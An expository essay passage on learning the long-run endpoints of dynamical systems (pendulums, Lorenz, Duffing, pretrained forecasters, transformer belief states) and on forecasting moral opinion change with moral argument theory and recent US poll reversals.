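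The pendulum's tangled basins are only part of the explanation. Zhang and Cornelius also simulated a system whose basins have simple shapes, a ring of nine oscillators in which each is pulled towards the rhythm of its neighbours. Forecasters with general-purpose features did about as well as guessing, while those with the exact terms were right more than 99% of the time. Adding data doesn't reliably help. *How more data can hurt* (2024) reports that training on more trajectories of the same magnetic pendulum can make next-generation reservoir computers unstable, even when their features include the magnetic force terms.

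### Good next steps and a wrong climate

A chaotic system never comes to rest, so the long-run target is its climate, meaning how much time it spends in each of its possible states. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) tested whether a network could reproduce the climate of the Lorenz system, three equations that give a simplified description of air circulating as it is heated. They trained the network on 10,000 points to predict how the state is changing at each moment. Its average error on 8,000 further points was below 5%. But when they ran it forward from its own predictions, it followed a path unlike almost every path of the true system and spent the wrong amounts of time in different states.

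Park and colleagues then trained a similar network to match the derivatives of the true rule as well as its values. The derivatives describe how a small change in the current state affects the next one. They scored the rollouts by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. Adding derivatives cut the distance between the predicted climate and the true one from 18.97 to 0.68. For two other network designs, it fell from 1.36 to 0.14 and from 10.54 to 1.31. The networks trained without derivatives were about as accurate on single steps, so the usual test score would not have distinguished them from the networks trained with derivatives.

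A predictor can be almost right about every next state and badly wrong about derivatives. For example, adding the ripple 0.001 sin(1000(*x* − 0.5)) to the contraction 0.5*x* + 0.25 changes the forecast by at most 0.001. But it raises the slope at the fixed point, 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.5. Small differences there then grow by half at each step instead of halving, so the point repels nearby states instead of attracting them. Rollouts still settle about 0.002 to either side of 0.5, within the bound *e*/(1 − *k*), because the true rule is a contraction. No such bound holds for a chaotic rule. In the Lorenz experiment, the network trained only on values was about right on how fast small errors grow along the attractor, but wrong on the much faster rate at which the true system pulls stray states back to it.

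Park and colleagues explain the improvement with a property called *shadowing*. For an idealized class of chaotic systems, mathematicians have proved that if a model is close enough to the true rule in both values and derivatives, then a path of the model stays close to some path of the true system forever, though the two may start at slightly different points. Closeness in values alone does not guarantee this. A model with this property can still have the wrong climate, because it may follow one of the true system's few untypical paths, such as the one that stays at 0.75 forever under the logistic map.

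For moral views, the derivative corresponds to the contraction factor. Researchers could estimate this factor only roughly, by comparing people who start from different views. They could learn little about it from a record of one person's changing answers. For the Lorenz system, by contrast, they can calculate the derivatives from the equations.

### Basins that the data never visited

Most of the moral reflection that researchers could observe starts from ordinary views. If other starting views lead to other endpoints, a predictor would have to infer those endpoints from data about people who never came near them. The Duffing system is a simple physical example of this problem. It behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. In one version, the force on the ball at position *x*, apart from friction, is *x* − 0.1*x*³. This force is zero at the bottoms of the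 valleys, at about −3.16 and 3.16, and at the top of the hill between them.

Suppose an observer who has seen only the left valley measures a force of −0.9 at *x* = −1 and −1.2 at *x* = −2. If they assume that the force has the form *px* + *qx*³, the measurements give *p* = 1 and *q* = −0.1. The formula then predicts a second valley at *x* = 3.16, which the observer has never seen. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the observer has the right list of possible terms, one trajectory from one basin determines the whole system, unless it is one of the special trajectories that leave the coefficients ambiguous.

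Without the right list, data from one basin don't determine the shape of the other. A model that fits the left valley perfectly will fit it just as well if only its right side is changed, whether that moves the second valley to 5 or removes it. Göring and colleagues prove that among flexible models, infinitely many have no error in the basin that supplied the data but a substantial error outside it. More observations from the left valley can't rule any of them out.

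The training procedure then determines which of these models results. Göring and colleagues trained three common types of forecaster on four trajectories from one Duffing basin, 50 times each, and found that they generally failed on the other basin. The same designs learned both basins when the data covered both. The researchers also took networks that already predicted both basins well and trained them further on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed. So a network can lose the ability to predict an endpoint, and testing it on familiar cases won't reveal the loss.

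Göring and colleagues found two reasons for this. Networks with the usual random starting weights nearly always begin with a single attractor, and training on data from only one basin tends to move the weights out of the narrow region where the network reproduces both.

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) later found a more favourable case in *Learning Beyond Experience*. They trained standard reservoir computers, with no list of terms, on ten Duffing trajectories that all ended in the left-hand valley. The forecasts correctly settled in the right-hand valley from most starting points that lead there, with errors mainly near the boundary. On the magnetic pendulum, a larger network trained on 100 trajectories from one basin predicted the correct magnet about 67% of the time across all three basins. Guessing the magnet nearest to the bob when the forecast began was correct 47% of the time. Only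 9 of 90,000 forecasts settled somewhere that isn't a real resting point. These forecasts began after short warm-ups, when the outcome was still nearly as hard to predict as at the start.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that several models fit the data. Norton and colleagues suggest that their training method favours the simple models among these. The Duffing landscape is simple and symmetrical, so favouring simple models tends to give the right answer. Whether it would do so for moral views depends on whether people's responses to unfamiliar arguments are a simple continuation of their responses to familiar ones.

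The result also depended on which trajectories the network was trained on. When these started far from the valley bottoms, training on one basin worked about as well as training on both. When they started within four units of the centre, the network missed the second valley and predicted a resting point near 1.11 that doesn't exist. A ball that starts far out rolls through both valleys before friction traps it in one, so its path also provides information about the valley where it doesn't stop. If reflection works similarly, people who waver for a long time between eating meat and giving it up would tell a forecaster more about both endpoints than people who were always fairly settled.

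In all these experiments the landscape stays the same. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, study systems in which an outside condition changes until it reaches a *tipping point*, where the long-run behaviour changes in kind, for instance because an attractor disappears. They call prediction beyond the conditions seen in training "essentially unresolved". They train one network on many related systems and describe each system by a few numbers. Earlier researchers had noticed that these numbers often track the outside condition, such as the infection rate in an epidemic. In principle, someone could then raise a number past the range in the training data and see what the network predicts.

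In practice this tended to fail, partly because one number controlled both how quickly states settle and where they settle. Under the rule *kx* + *c*, the fixed point is *c*/(1 − *k*), so changing *k* to make states settle more slowly also moves the fixed point, by an enormous amount as *k* approaches 1. In physical systems, one often changes without the other. Trede and colleagues used separate numbers for the two and penalized the network when a change in conditions altered more of its weights than necessary. Their networks could then predict behaviour past a tipping point without any data from there. The method relies on having many related systems to learn from, and on outside conditions that enter the true equations in a simple way. They also derive a limit on how far such extrapolation stays reliable.

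### Forecasters trained on many other systems

The forecasters described so far were trained on the system, or family of systems, that they had to predict. A *pretrained* forecaster is trained on a large collection of other time series, then predicts a new one from a short stretch of it, called the *context*, without further training. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested one called Chronos, whose training data included no chaotic systems. They used 135 chaotic systems with 20 starting points each, and each time gave Chronos 512 data points and had it predict the next 300.

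The largest versions of Chronos followed the true path for up to about one *Lyapunov time*, the time in which a small error grows roughly 2.7-fold. That was longer than almost all the networks that Zhang and Gilpin had trained separately on each system. The forecasts then diverged from the true path, as they must in a chaotic system, but they stayed in a region shaped much like the true attractor and so still gave a fairly good picture of the system's long-run behavior.

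How Chronos made these forecasts limits what one can conclude from them. Zhang and Gilpin found that its forecasts were better when the last stretch of the context resembled an earlier one, and they argue that much of its success came from copying what had followed the earlier stretch, which they call *context parroting*. Copying works reasonably well because a chaotic system keeps returning close to its past states. When they made the systems change irreversibly over time, the forecasts got worse.

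Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, ran the forecasts for 10,000 steps and judged Chronos more harshly. On the Lorenz system, Chronos settled into repeating a fixed pattern. Small errors grow at a rate of about 0.87 per unit of time in the true system, but the rate was about 0.02 in the Chronos rollout, close to that of a perfectly regular cycle. A few hundred points would look like a plausible attractor, and only the longer rollout shows that the irregular movement has gone.

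Hemmer and Durstewitz built an alternative called DynaMix, which has about 10,000 adjustable weights, far fewer than the large Chronos models. They trained it on only 34 simulated systems. On 54 new ones, it reproduced the long-run behaviour better than Chronos and the other pretrained forecasters they tried, and its forecasts ten steps ahead were about as good as the best of theirs. Its error-growth rate on the Lorenz system was 0.96. Chronos did better on some data, such as hourly road traffic, where it matched the long-run behaviour more closely and had a lower ordinary forecast error.

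Much of DynaMix's improvement came from how Hemmer and Durstewitz trained it. During training, DynaMix runs on its own forecasts for long stretches and is corrected with data at chosen intervals, so the training penalizes mistakes that would build up in a rollout. When they replaced this with a standard method, the long-run results became worse. This training requires records long enough to show how a rollout should have gone. DynaMix also has severe difficulty with tipping points and systems whose statistics change over time.

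Reflection that leads someone to a new view is a change of this kind. If the meat-eater's views have fluctuated for a year, a forecaster that copies her past will predict more fluctuation, and it may be right for months. But it couldn't predict that she will eventually settle on a view she has never held.

### What next-step training puts inside a network

A rollout tests for an implicit endpoint. A network's internal activity might also contain information about the distant future, and there is a general argument that training a network to predict the next step puts some there.

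Suppose a process generates symbols in groups of three. The first two are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the third is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. After the first symbol, the best prediction for the second is 50% for each value, whatever the first was. A network scored only on that prediction could discard the first symbol without doing worse. A network scored at every position needs to keep it, because the first two symbols together determine the third, while the second alone leaves both values equally likely. Training on next-symbol prediction therefore rewards the network for keeping information that doesn't help predict the next symbol but helps predict a later one.

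The general argument uses the fact that the probability of a whole future is a product of one-step probabilities:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ | past) = P(*x*₁ | past) × P(*x*₂ | past, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | past, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

If two pasts give different probabilities to some future sequence, at least one factor on the right must differ, so there is a later step at which the best prediction after one past differs from the best prediction after the other. Suppose a network carries forward only an internal state, which it updates with each new symbol. If its state were the same after both pasts, it would remain the same in both cases as long as the same symbols followed, and the network would make the same prediction at the step where the best predictions differ. That prediction would be wrong after at least one of the pasts. A network of this kind that predicts optimally at every step must therefore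 have different internal states for any two pasts that give different probabilities to some future sequence.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can access all the earlier symbols in their context, so they could retrieve the first toss only when they need it. The argument shows that the information must remain available to them, but experiments are needed to establish whether they work it out in advance.

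In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from a process called Mess3, which moves at random among three hidden states. Each symbol is only partial evidence about the hidden state, so an ideal observer keeps a *belief*, a list *η* of three probabilities, one for each state. For each symbol *x*, a table *T*ₓ gives the chance of each move between hidden states happening while the process produces *x*. After seeing *x*, the observer replaces *η* with *ηT*ₓ, rescaled to add up to 1. The belief determines the probability of every possible future sequence, which the observer can calculate by multiplying *η* by the table for each symbol in turn and adding up the entries of the result.

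Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all the beliefs that an observer of Mess3 could reach form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's internal activity on many sequences and looked for a *linear projection*, a fixed weighted sum for each coordinate, that would turn the activity into the ideal observer's beliefs. They found one whose points closely reproduced the fractal, even though nobody had trained the network to track hidden states. The network predicted better when the match was closer.

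For some processes, though, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so a network could match the beliefs just by storing its next prediction. The three-symbol process with matching tosses is a harder case because different beliefs give the same next prediction. Shai and colleagues also studied a process of this type and found the beliefs spread across several layers of the transformer, where they contained information about the future beyond the next symbol.

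Information about a process's whole future doesn't always include information about where a particular run will end. The hidden states of Mess3 keep mixing, so the probabilities for the distant future are the same whatever the observer believes now. But it does when the process has several possible endings and each step gives evidence about which one is coming. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins, one landing heads 60% of the time and the other 40%, and then tosses it forever. Each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If *p* is the resulting probability of the first coin, the best prediction for the next toss is a 0.4 + 0.2*p* chance of heads. A network that predicts this correctly has effectively calculated *p*, which is also the probability that the share of heads will settle at 60% rather than 40%. This resembles the case in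 which every argument moves the meat-eater a tenth of the way to her endpoint.

But an endpoint can also affect the data only late in a sequence. Suppose a fair coin lands either way for 1,000 tosses and then always lands on whichever side came up first. A network trained on sequences of 100 tosses predicts just as well if it forgets the first toss. On sequences of 2,000, a network that forgets the first toss guesses toss 1,001 wrong half the time, but it can then predict every later toss from that one. Remembering the first toss therefore provides only one bit of useful information in 2,000 tosses, and training may well fail to pick up so weak a signal.

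The argument therefore applies only to futures that occur in the training data, and in practice only to those that occur often enough to affect the score. If every training sequence stops at step 100, training does not reward the network for distinguishing two pasts that first lead to different outcomes at step 101. How the network treats them depends on its design and on what else it has learned, as with the unvisited Duffing basin.

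### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Even when a network accurately predicts futures that occur in training, it may not have learned the law that produces them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this with an *inductive bias probe*. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some ways of extending its data over others. The probe repeatedly fits a pretrained network to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed theory of the world, then compares the functions the network learns. If the network has learned the theory, it should extend each dataset in a way consistent with the theory. For example, if two different-looking histories put a planet in the same physical state, the network should tend to treat them alike.

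Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to a network they had trained to predict planetary orbits. The network predicted orbits well, but when they adapted it to new tasks about the same planets, such as predicting the gravitational force on them, it did not apply Newtonian mechanics. It behaved more like a collection of shortcuts that worked for the original task.

A circular orbit shows how this can happen. If someone records a planet's position at equal intervals, each coordinate obeys *x*ₜ₊₁ = *cx*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁, where *c* depends only on the angle the planet covers in one interval. Three recorded positions are generally enough to calculate *c*, and the formula then predicts the planet's position at every later interval. The formula contains no mass or force. If the sun suddenly doubled in mass, someone could use Newton's laws to calculate the new orbit, but the formula would still give the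 old one.

A defender of such networks could reply that the probe measures what a network does after brief retraining, and that the network might contain Newton's laws in a form that this doesn't reveal. They could also reply that orbits alone give a network little reason to learn about forces, so training on more varied tasks might produce a different result. Both replies are reasonable, and the second fits the argument about sequences, which implies only that a network will learn what helps with its training data. The two experiments are compatible because the transformer that learned the beliefs for Mess3 needed them to predict the sequences it saw, while the orbit network could predict orbits without learning about forces.

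The formula for the circular orbit also shows that a predictor can get the long run right without the underlying law, as long as conditions stay the same. Idealizing a person's values changes the conditions, because it means working out what the meat-eater would think if she knew more, had more time and reasoned better. Hardly anyone in the data is in that position. A predictor that had learned only the regularities of ordinary conversation might forecast her ordinary future correctly and still be useless for predicting her idealized views.

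### From pendulums to moral views

Rollouts would need separate testing for moral argument too, since a forecaster with an error of 0.0005 could still choose the wrong magnet almost half the time. Assumptions would also matter. When a forecaster succeeded in basins it had never seen, it had either the right terms or a preference for simplicity that happened to suit the system. Nobody has a list of the terms that govern moral reflection, so a forecast of its endpoint would rely on a preference for simplicity, and nobody has checked whether that preference suits moral reflection.

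Measurement is a more serious problem for people than for pendulums. An error of one percent in the assumed positions of the magnets ruined the best forecaster's predictions, and no survey measures the meat-eater's confidence that precisely, let alone her trust in her friend or her beliefs about a chicken's mind. A network can sometimes make up for a missing measurement. Norton and colleagues withheld the pendulum's velocity from theirs, but the network could recover it from successive positions. A long series of the meat-eater's answers might similarly reveal some of what a single answer leaves out. But the simulated positions were exact, while her answers vary with her mood and the wording of the question. She also keeps meeting new arguments, whereas nothing outside the system disturbs the pendulum after its release.

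The large number of people is an advantage, because researchers could treat them as a family of related systems, as Trede and colleagues do with physical systems. They could describe each person by a few numbers, such as how quickly arguments change her views and where those views tend to settle. Separating these two numbers would matter for the same reason as in the physical systems. It is an open question whether people are similar enough for this to work.

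The greatest difference is that physicists have records of systems that reached their final state. Even the forecasters trained on a single basin had data on trajectories that ended in it, and researchers could check the other basins against the true equations. No such record exists for moral reflection, where the longest histories come from people who thought about a question for decades and then died. By the argument about sequences, training on these histories rewards a network for storing whatever helps predict a person's views over a lifetime. If the endpoint of her reflection influences her views during that time, the network may store some information about it, but if the endpoint would show only after a thousand years of reflection, the training data would not reward the network for representing it.

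## Forecasting public opinion from the arguments on each side

No one has observed the end of moral reflection, but pollsters have asked Americans the same moral questions for about fifty years, long enough for some opinions to go from rare to common. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and Irina Vartanova of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm have tested a rule for how such opinions change, called *moral argument theory*. A little algebra gives the endpoint the rule predicts, and its forecasts are specific enough that polls could refute them. Here the state is the share of a population that holds an opinion, rather than one person's confidence as before.

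### Measuring which side has the better arguments

Psychologists who work on moral foundations theory call arguments about harm, fairness and liberty *individualizing*, because these concern what happens to individuals. They call arguments about loyalty, authority and purity *binding*, because these concern a group and its order. In surveys, most people rate individualizing arguments as relevant to right and wrong, but they differ widely over binding ones. Moral argument theory simplifies this by dividing people into moral liberals, who respond only to individualizing arguments, and moral conservatives, who respond equally to both kinds.

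An opinion has an *argument advantage* if individualizing arguments support it better than they support its opposite. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) measured this by asking people a yes-or-no question and showing them a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Participants ticked the arguments that supported their own answer, then the ones they would expect from someone who answered the other way.

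Suppose a participant thinks harm and fairness support the view that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and liberty supports the view that it is fine. The survey counted four kinds of individualizing argument, treating violence separately from other harm, so this participant's score for "wrong" is 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. The average of this score over all participants is the opinion's argument advantage, which can range from −1 to 1.

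Scores from liberal and conservative participants correlated at 0.92 across 27 issues, so the measure doesn't simply reflect which side the raters are on. The raters might still share a bias that comparing the two groups can't reveal. Most of them probably knew which opinions had been growing more popular, and it may be easier to think of respectable arguments for a view that is gaining support.

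The theory also assumes that people of each type respond to arguments as described, and early experiments testing this assumption gave mixed results. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Their results supported the assumption that individualizing arguments can sway everyone and binding arguments can sway conservatives.

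### The rule for two groups

In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) turn these assumptions into a response rule for a population. Let *q* be the share of people who are moral liberals, *l* the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion, and *c* the share of conservatives who hold it. Overall support is then *m* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c*.

At each step, everyone has a small probability *d* of hearing a randomly chosen person argue for that person's own opinion. A listener who holds the opposite opinion may switch. Conservatives switch with probability *s* in either direction. Liberals switch to the advantaged opinion with probability *s*, but away from it with probability only (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the argument advantage, between 0 and 1. The changes in support per step are therefore

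change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*m* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *m*)]

change in *c* = *ds*[(1 − *c*)*m* − *c*(1 − *m*)] = *dsq*(*l* − *c*).

In each bracket, the first term counts people who oppose the opinion and hear someone argue for it. The second counts people who hold it and hear someone argue against it.

Suppose that half of each group holds the advantaged opinion, the groups are equally large, *a* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.1. Of 1,000 liberals who each hear one argument, about 250 oppose the opinion and hear the case for it, and 25 of them switch. Another 250 hold the opinion and hear the case against it, but only 15 of them switch. Support among liberals therefore rises from 50% to 51%. Among 1,000 conservatives, 25 switch each way, so support stays at 50%. In the next round, slightly more than half of all speakers hold the advantaged opinion, so conservatives hear the case for it a little more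 often and start to move towards it too, even though they find both sides' arguments equally persuasive.

### Why support ends at 0% or 100%

At a fixed point, the second equation requires *l* = *c*, since conservatives keep moving for as long as the groups differ. If both groups have the same support *p*, overall support is also *p*, and the first equation becomes

change in *l* = *ds* × *a* × *p*(1 − *p*).

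This is zero only if *p* is 0 or 1, so the only fixed points are unanimous rejection and unanimous acceptance.

To see which of them attracts other states, we can add the two equations together, weighted by the size of each group. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

change in *m* = *dsqa* × *l*(1 − *m*).

Switches in the two directions balance across the population, except that liberals who hold the advantaged opinion resist some of the arguments against it. Overall support therefore never falls. It stands still only if everyone holds the opinion or no liberal does, and if only conservatives hold it, some liberals pick it up at the next step. From any start above 0%, support rises towards 100%. Unanimous rejection is a fixed point only because nobody is left to make the better argument, and a few supporters are enough to end it. (The model ignores chance, which could eliminate the last supporters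 in a small population.)

The sign of the argument advantage determines where opinion ends up, and its size affects only how quickly opinion gets there. When the groups are close together, each step adds about *dsqa* to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the share who hold the opinion divided by the share who don't. Doubling the argument advantage, or the share of liberals, roughly halves the time needed to get from one level of support to another.

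A small error in an advantage near zero can therefore reverse the predicted endpoint. An opinion with an advantage of 0.01 should eventually spread to everyone, while one with an advantage of −0.01 should disappear. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling consider measured advantages below 0.1 too uncertain to show which side is ahead, and 40 of the 108 opinions they studied fall below that threshold. Support for such an opinion will hardly change over the next few years, so a forecaster can predict it fairly well for that period without knowing which way it will end. The same is true of the undecided meat-eater near the boundary between two basins.

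### Forecasts for the United States

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, tested the theory on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about moral issues since the 1970s. Their forecast starts from an opinion's latest popularity *y* and adds a constant drift *r* per unit of time *t* to its log odds:

log odds of future *y* = log odds of current *y* + *rt*.

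Strimling and colleagues compared three ways of setting *r*. The "no change" forecast sets it to zero, and the trend forecast uses the opinion's own past trend. The argument forecast calculates it as α + β × (argument advantage), with the same α and β for every opinion. They estimated α and β by comparing the past trends of many opinions with their argument advantages. One opinion's trend is noisy because each survey samples different people, but much of this noise cancels across dozens of opinions. The estimates of α were 0.01 or less. The theory implies that α should be zero, because an opinion with no argument advantage should have no drift.

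The researchers first checked how well each method would have predicted 63 opinions in 2018 from data available two to eight years earlier. The errors below are mean squared errors, with opinions measured in percentage points.

| Years ahead | Argument forecast | Trend forecast | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 6 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| 8 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |

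The argument forecast reduces the squared error by about a quarter at two years, compared with a forecast of "no change". At eight years the reduction is more than half, and the typical error is about 4.5 points instead of 6.7.

The forecast's advantage over "no change" is larger over longer periods because drift grows faster than random variation, as it did in the simple rule with noise, and sampling error is about as large after two years as after eight. A constant drift moves opinion four times as far in eight years as in two, so the squared error from ignoring it is 16 times as large. The improvement over "no change" was 2.2 at two years. If it grew with the square of the time, it would be about 9 at four years, 20 at six and 35 at eight. The actual improvements were 7.4, 19.6 and 25.0, so these estimates fit well up to six years but are too high at eight.

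The direction of change can therefore be easier to predict over eight years than over two, but the size isn't, since the argument forecast's error was about three times as large at eight years as at two. All four forecasts ended in 2018, so anything unusual about that year's survey would have affected them all. The forecasts used polls only up to their starting dates, but the argument ratings they used came from years after 2010, by which time some of the changes had already happened.

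Strimling and colleagues avoided hindsight by registering forecasts before the next survey's results came out. The pandemic delayed that survey from 2020 to 2021 and moved it from face-to-face interviews to the web, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The survey included 60 of the opinions they had forecast. The argument forecast's squared error was 29.7, against 32.7 for a forecast of "no change". The difference was statistically significant and met the success criterion they had set in advance. But the trend forecast also scored 29.7, so this test didn't show that knowing the arguments adds anything to knowing the trend.

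The argument forecast got the direction right for 68% of the 60 items and the trend forecast for 60%, compared with about half for guessing. These results are weaker evidence than 60 independent items would provide, because many of the items overlap. For example, several are about free speech for different groups.

All the methods did worse over these three years than over the four years to 2018. Strimling and colleagues blame the change of survey method and two political shocks, the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. The argument forecast did especially badly on free speech for people who advocate a military takeover, with a squared error of 160.8, compared with 128.2 for the "no change" forecast.

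When Strimling and colleagues removed 14 items connected with the shocks, the argument forecast's error fell to 15.7, against 18.3 for the trend and 21.3 for "no change", and it got the direction right for 76% of the remaining items. They hadn't preregistered this exclusion, and someone who knows the results can usually find an event to explain a miss. But they kept a question about spanking children, on which the argument forecast was off by almost ten points, so they did not simply remove the largest misses.

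Even the small improvement in the main test is harder to achieve than it looks. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists made monthly forecasts, up to a year ahead, of trends such as political polarization and racial bias. On average they did no better than simple statistical models, including one that assumes only random change. But the forecasts covered short periods, in which drift has little time to build up.

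### Ninety-four societies

In a 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues examined 33 moral issues in 94 societies, using international surveys that began in the 1980s. They also asked 965 people in the United States and Greece for new ratings of the arguments, and the two countries' ratings agreed almost perfectly. They then compared each opinion's argument advantage with its average rate of change across societies.

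In the preregistered analyses, the correlation was 0.87 for ten issues in one set of surveys and 0.54 for 15 issues in another. With all 33 issues and all the available data, it was 0.63. For binding arguments, the correlation was −0.65, so opinions tended to move away from the side that loyalty, authority and purity supported. The effect of argument advantage was stronger in societies that relied more on individualizing arguments, as the model predicts for a population with more liberals.

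Forecasts can often get the direction wrong even when the correlation is high, and the theory's endpoint depends only on direction. In the estimates based on all the data, one side has an argument advantage of at least 0.3 on 16 of the 33 issues, and opinion moved towards that side on 13 of them. On the other 17 issues, opinion moved towards the advantaged side only six times. For example, individualizing arguments count against parents beating their children, yet acceptance of it rose slightly in the 35 countries with data. The theory seems to work well when one side has a clear advantage and poorly otherwise.

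The largest forecasting error was on giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens. Participants thought that individualizing arguments favoured equal rights, with a clear advantage of 0.47, about the same as for accepting unmarried couples living together. Acceptance of unmarried couples rose, but support for immigrants' rights fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the number of migrants grew and people became more worried about the economic and social consequences, which the list of moral arguments doesn't capture. If so, the error came from a change in circumstances that kept pushing opinion in one direction, rather than from random noise.

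The fastest change was in acceptance of homosexuality, whose log odds rose by about 0.65 per decade across the societies studied, multiplying the odds by about 1.9 every ten years. If 30% of a population accepts homosexuality now, the log odds are −0.85. Adding 0.65 gives −0.20, or 45% acceptance after a decade. At the same rate, acceptance reaches 61% after two decades and 75% after three, and passes 99% about 84 years from now. The changes over the first three decades resemble those that have occurred in several countries, but the later projection assumes that the rate stays the same for another half century.

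### Reversals since 2022

The registered US forecasts run to 2030, so newer polls can already test them in part. The General Social Survey's *homosex* question asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" was 57% in 2018, 62% in 2021 and 61% in 2022, then fell to about 55% in 2024. At the worldwide rate of 0.65 per decade, it would have risen from 57% in 2018 to about 66% in 2024.

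Changes in how the survey reaches people may have contributed. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, notes that people may answer sensitive questions more candidly on the web than to an interviewer. NORC, the research organization that runs the survey, used both methods in 2024. In an experiment it ran in 2022, the results didn't depend on which method people were offered first, but results from the mixture could still differ from those of the older face-to-face surveys. But the move to the web can't easily explain the fall since 2021, because the 2021 survey relied on the web too.

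Other polls also show a decline. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% in 2023 and 62% in 2026. Support for legal same-sex marriage fell from 71% to 65%. PRRI's *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States* reports that support for laws against discrimination peaked at 80% in 2022 and fell to 75% in 2024, still above its 2015 level.

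The decline extends to several issues. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five out of 20 behaviours, including birth control, gambling and having a baby outside marriage, fell by six to nine points in the year to May 2026. Gallup concludes that the long trend towards more permissive attitudes has mostly levelled off or reversed. Some opinions are still moving in their earlier direction. Acceptance of the death penalty is at a record low of 52%, and in the General Social Survey, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from about half in 2018 to about 60% in 2024.

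A defender of the theory can point out that acceptance of same-sex relations has stalled before. In every survey from 1973 to 1991, between 11% and 16% of those who gave a definite answer to the General Social Survey's question chose "not wrong at all". The share fell from 16% in 1976 to 13% in 1990, a drop of 0.25 in log odds, nearly as large as the drop of about 0.3 between 2021 and 2024. The large increase came afterwards. A forecaster who projected the trend in 1991 would have expected almost no change, but might have predicted the direction correctly by measuring the arguments.

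But those two decades are also evidence against a constant drift. If the arguments had the same force throughout, acceptance should have risen substantially by 1991. The delay fits the theory if people rarely discussed the subject at first, which would make *d* small. Then we might still be able to predict the direction of the change, but not its timing.

The present reversal also lets us test whether a temporary shock is hiding a continuing drift. Starting from Gallup's 64% in 2023, a drift of 0.65 per decade would have brought acceptance to about 68% by 2026, but Gallup measured 62%. About 750 people answer each of these questions a year, with a margin of error of five points, so the gap doesn't settle the question. In the General Social Survey, the same drift would make up for the fall since 2021 by about 2029. If acceptance is still near 55% then, it will be hard to argue that the old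 drift continued throughout.

Party differences are a more direct problem for the model. Between 2022 and 2026, acceptance of gay or lesbian relations fell by 21 points among Republicans, to 35%, and stayed at about 81% among Democrats. In the model, conservative support changes by *dsq*(*l* − *c*), which is positive whenever conservatives are behind liberals, so their support can't fall in that situation. If conservatives stopped listening to liberals altogether, it would only stop rising. Party isn't the same as moral type, and some people have changed parties, but a fall this large suggests an influence that the two equations leave out. Gallup notes that the fall happened while conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes.

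Generational change may not restore the trend either. In 2024 Gallup expected support to start growing again in the coming decades if younger adults and later generations remained more supportive. But people under 30 are now slightly less supportive of laws against discrimination than people aged 65 and over. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* reports that between 2015 and 2025, support for these laws fell from 80% to 70% among those aged 18 to 29 and rose from 61% to 74% among those aged 65 and over.

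### From a forecast to an endpoint

In *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023) predict that a moral policy will gain support over time if and only if it has an argument advantage. They treat social movements and political events as causes of temporary change. For 35 US policies, the correlation between argument advantage and past trend was 0.79. Even if all the registered forecasts proved accurate, inferring where people's reflection would end would require further assumptions.

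One assumption is that the arguments stay fixed. Suppose an opinion has an advantage of 0.4 for fifty years, and then new facts or a new argument change it to −0.1. The polls show fifty years of rising support, but the endpoint is now 0%, because the model's endpoint depends only on which side has the advantage from some point onwards. Past polls contain no information about arguments nobody has thought of yet, which unlimited reflection would presumably include.

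The model also treats each person as permanently a moral conservative or a liberal, so it can't predict what happens if the meat-eater changes her mind about which kinds of argument matter. Reflection might lead her to do that, for instance by deciding that her disgust at slaughterhouses is or isn't a moral reason.

Another assumption is that influences without a direction of their own can be ignored. Strimling and colleagues reason that intuition, for example, may shape individuals' judgements without moving the whole population either way. That may be good enough for forecasting the direction of change, but such influences can still move the endpoint. Suppose arguments raise support *p* by 0.05*p*(1 − *p*) a year, and each year 1% of people also take up one of the two opinions at random. The yearly change becomes

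0.05*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.01(0.5 − *p*).

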